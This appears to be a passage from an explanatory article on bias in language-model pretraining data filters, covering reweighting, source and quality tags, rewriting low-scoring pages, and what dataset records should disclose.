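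Reweighting introduces a new bias that depends on the target used to set the topic shares. Wettig and colleagues chose their shares to improve results on HellaSwag and MMLU, so the balanced text favors material that helps on those two tests. A developer could instead match the topic shares of the pool or of the questions that users ask.

Even with a better target, balancing topics and formats would leave most of the filter's effect in place. Copying the mix of topics and formats that FineWeb-Edu's filter selects raised a model's perplexity on ordinary web text (higher means worse prediction) by 0.8, while using the filter itself raised it by 2.6. Most of the increase therefore came from which pages the filter chose within each topic and format. For example, health forums could regain their original share of the data and still lack the clumsily written posts that the filter removes.

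### Tagging sources instead of deleting them

A developer can keep a doubtful page and label it with its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's website address before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of a model trained normally on 240 billion. The final phase without addresses is necessary because models trained with addresses throughout did worse when the addresses were missing.

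Tags make the source part of the context, so the model averages less over dissimilar writers. Users can also choose a source. On a test of common sense, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% when it began with 4chan's. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's output less toxic. But if a developer made that address the default for every user, the output would again lean towards Wikipedia's style, even though no data had been deleted.

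Tags can also make a model worse at working out the source for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages. Models trained with tags did better when a long prompt gave them enough clues, but worse with short prompts. A model's default behaviour matters most when the prompt is short. Some developers already use tags in large models, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one trained with tags for source, language and type of content.

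Quality scores can serve as tags too. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a language model sort mathematical documents into five quality levels. They then continued training three versions of a 7.5-billion-parameter model on the top level alone, the top two and the top three, with each document labelled by level. Including the lower levels gave better results throughout. Training on the top level alone eventually made the model worse, probably because it saw the same documents too often. All three versions used labels, so the comparison shows the benefit of keeping more text but not how much the labels contributed.

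The model also learned from the labels what its judge considered good code, including habits that the task didn't call for. When the team asked for "high" quality code, the model gave its functions longer, more descriptive names. The name didn't match the one in the test in 58% of its answers, compared with 4% without a label, and the score fell from 49.6% to 21.8%. When the prompt specified the name, the "high" label raised the score from 52.1% to 59.4%.

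### Rewriting low-scoring pages

Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter language model to rewrite low-scoring pages in the style of Wikipedia, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. Replacing the original pages with the rewritten ones raised a model's average score on ten tests from 52.5% to 54.0%. Its CommonsenseQA score rose from 36.9% to 41.6%, but its MMLU score fell from 48.2% to 47.1%.

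The team did not check whether the rewriting kept the facts, as it is supposed to. They suggest that it may have introduced false information that lowered scores on some tests. They also found that the model left out more detail when it rewrote longer passages, so they split pages into short segments.

Rewriting is meant to change a page's style. A rewritten lupus post might still report that the patient stopped taking her tablets, but in the third person and in full sentences, so a model could learn the fact without learning how patients write. Su and colleagues mention loss of diversity as a risk but did not measure it. They also deleted rewrites shorter than 50 tokens, so a very short post could still be excluded.

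Nvidia has since extended the method to pages of medium-high quality. Rewriting them produced 2.1 trillion new tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The developers also translated pages into English and filtered them, then discovered during training that their classifiers had given high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday conversations. Machine translation may have raised the scores by making the text more polished, although the report does not establish the cause.

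### What a dataset record must contain

Outsiders can estimate a filter's bias only if the developer records what it removed. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) discloses more than many developers do. It reports that filtering removed 90.5% of the original 248.4 billion documents, and it gives the share removed at each stage. It also publishes the filtering rules, one of which lets pages about mathematics or computer code skip some of the later checks.

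The record also needs retention rates by characteristics such as language, topic, format and type of website. Rates for combinations of these are better than separate rates for each, since a filter could keep health pages and forums at average rates overall but remove most health forums. With these rates, anyone could calculate the weights for post-stratification.

Checking whether those weights are enough requires a random sample of rejected items, since they were not enough in the second lupus example. Each item in the sample should come with its scores and the stage that removed it. For web pages, a list of addresses and crawl dates may be enough, because the archive keeps the text, so the developer doesn't have to republish pornography or private details.

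Records of human judgements should include how many people had the chance to answer, how many did, and the judgements that screening removed, with the reason for each. Eckman and colleagues also recommend keeping data on how people worked, such as the time they spent on each screen, which can help identify careless answers. PAIR also requires annotators' characteristics, in the same categories as a census or a good survey. In a project with 14 annotators, a published age and nationality could identify someone, so a small project may have to release totals for broad groups or let outside auditors see the full records in confidence.
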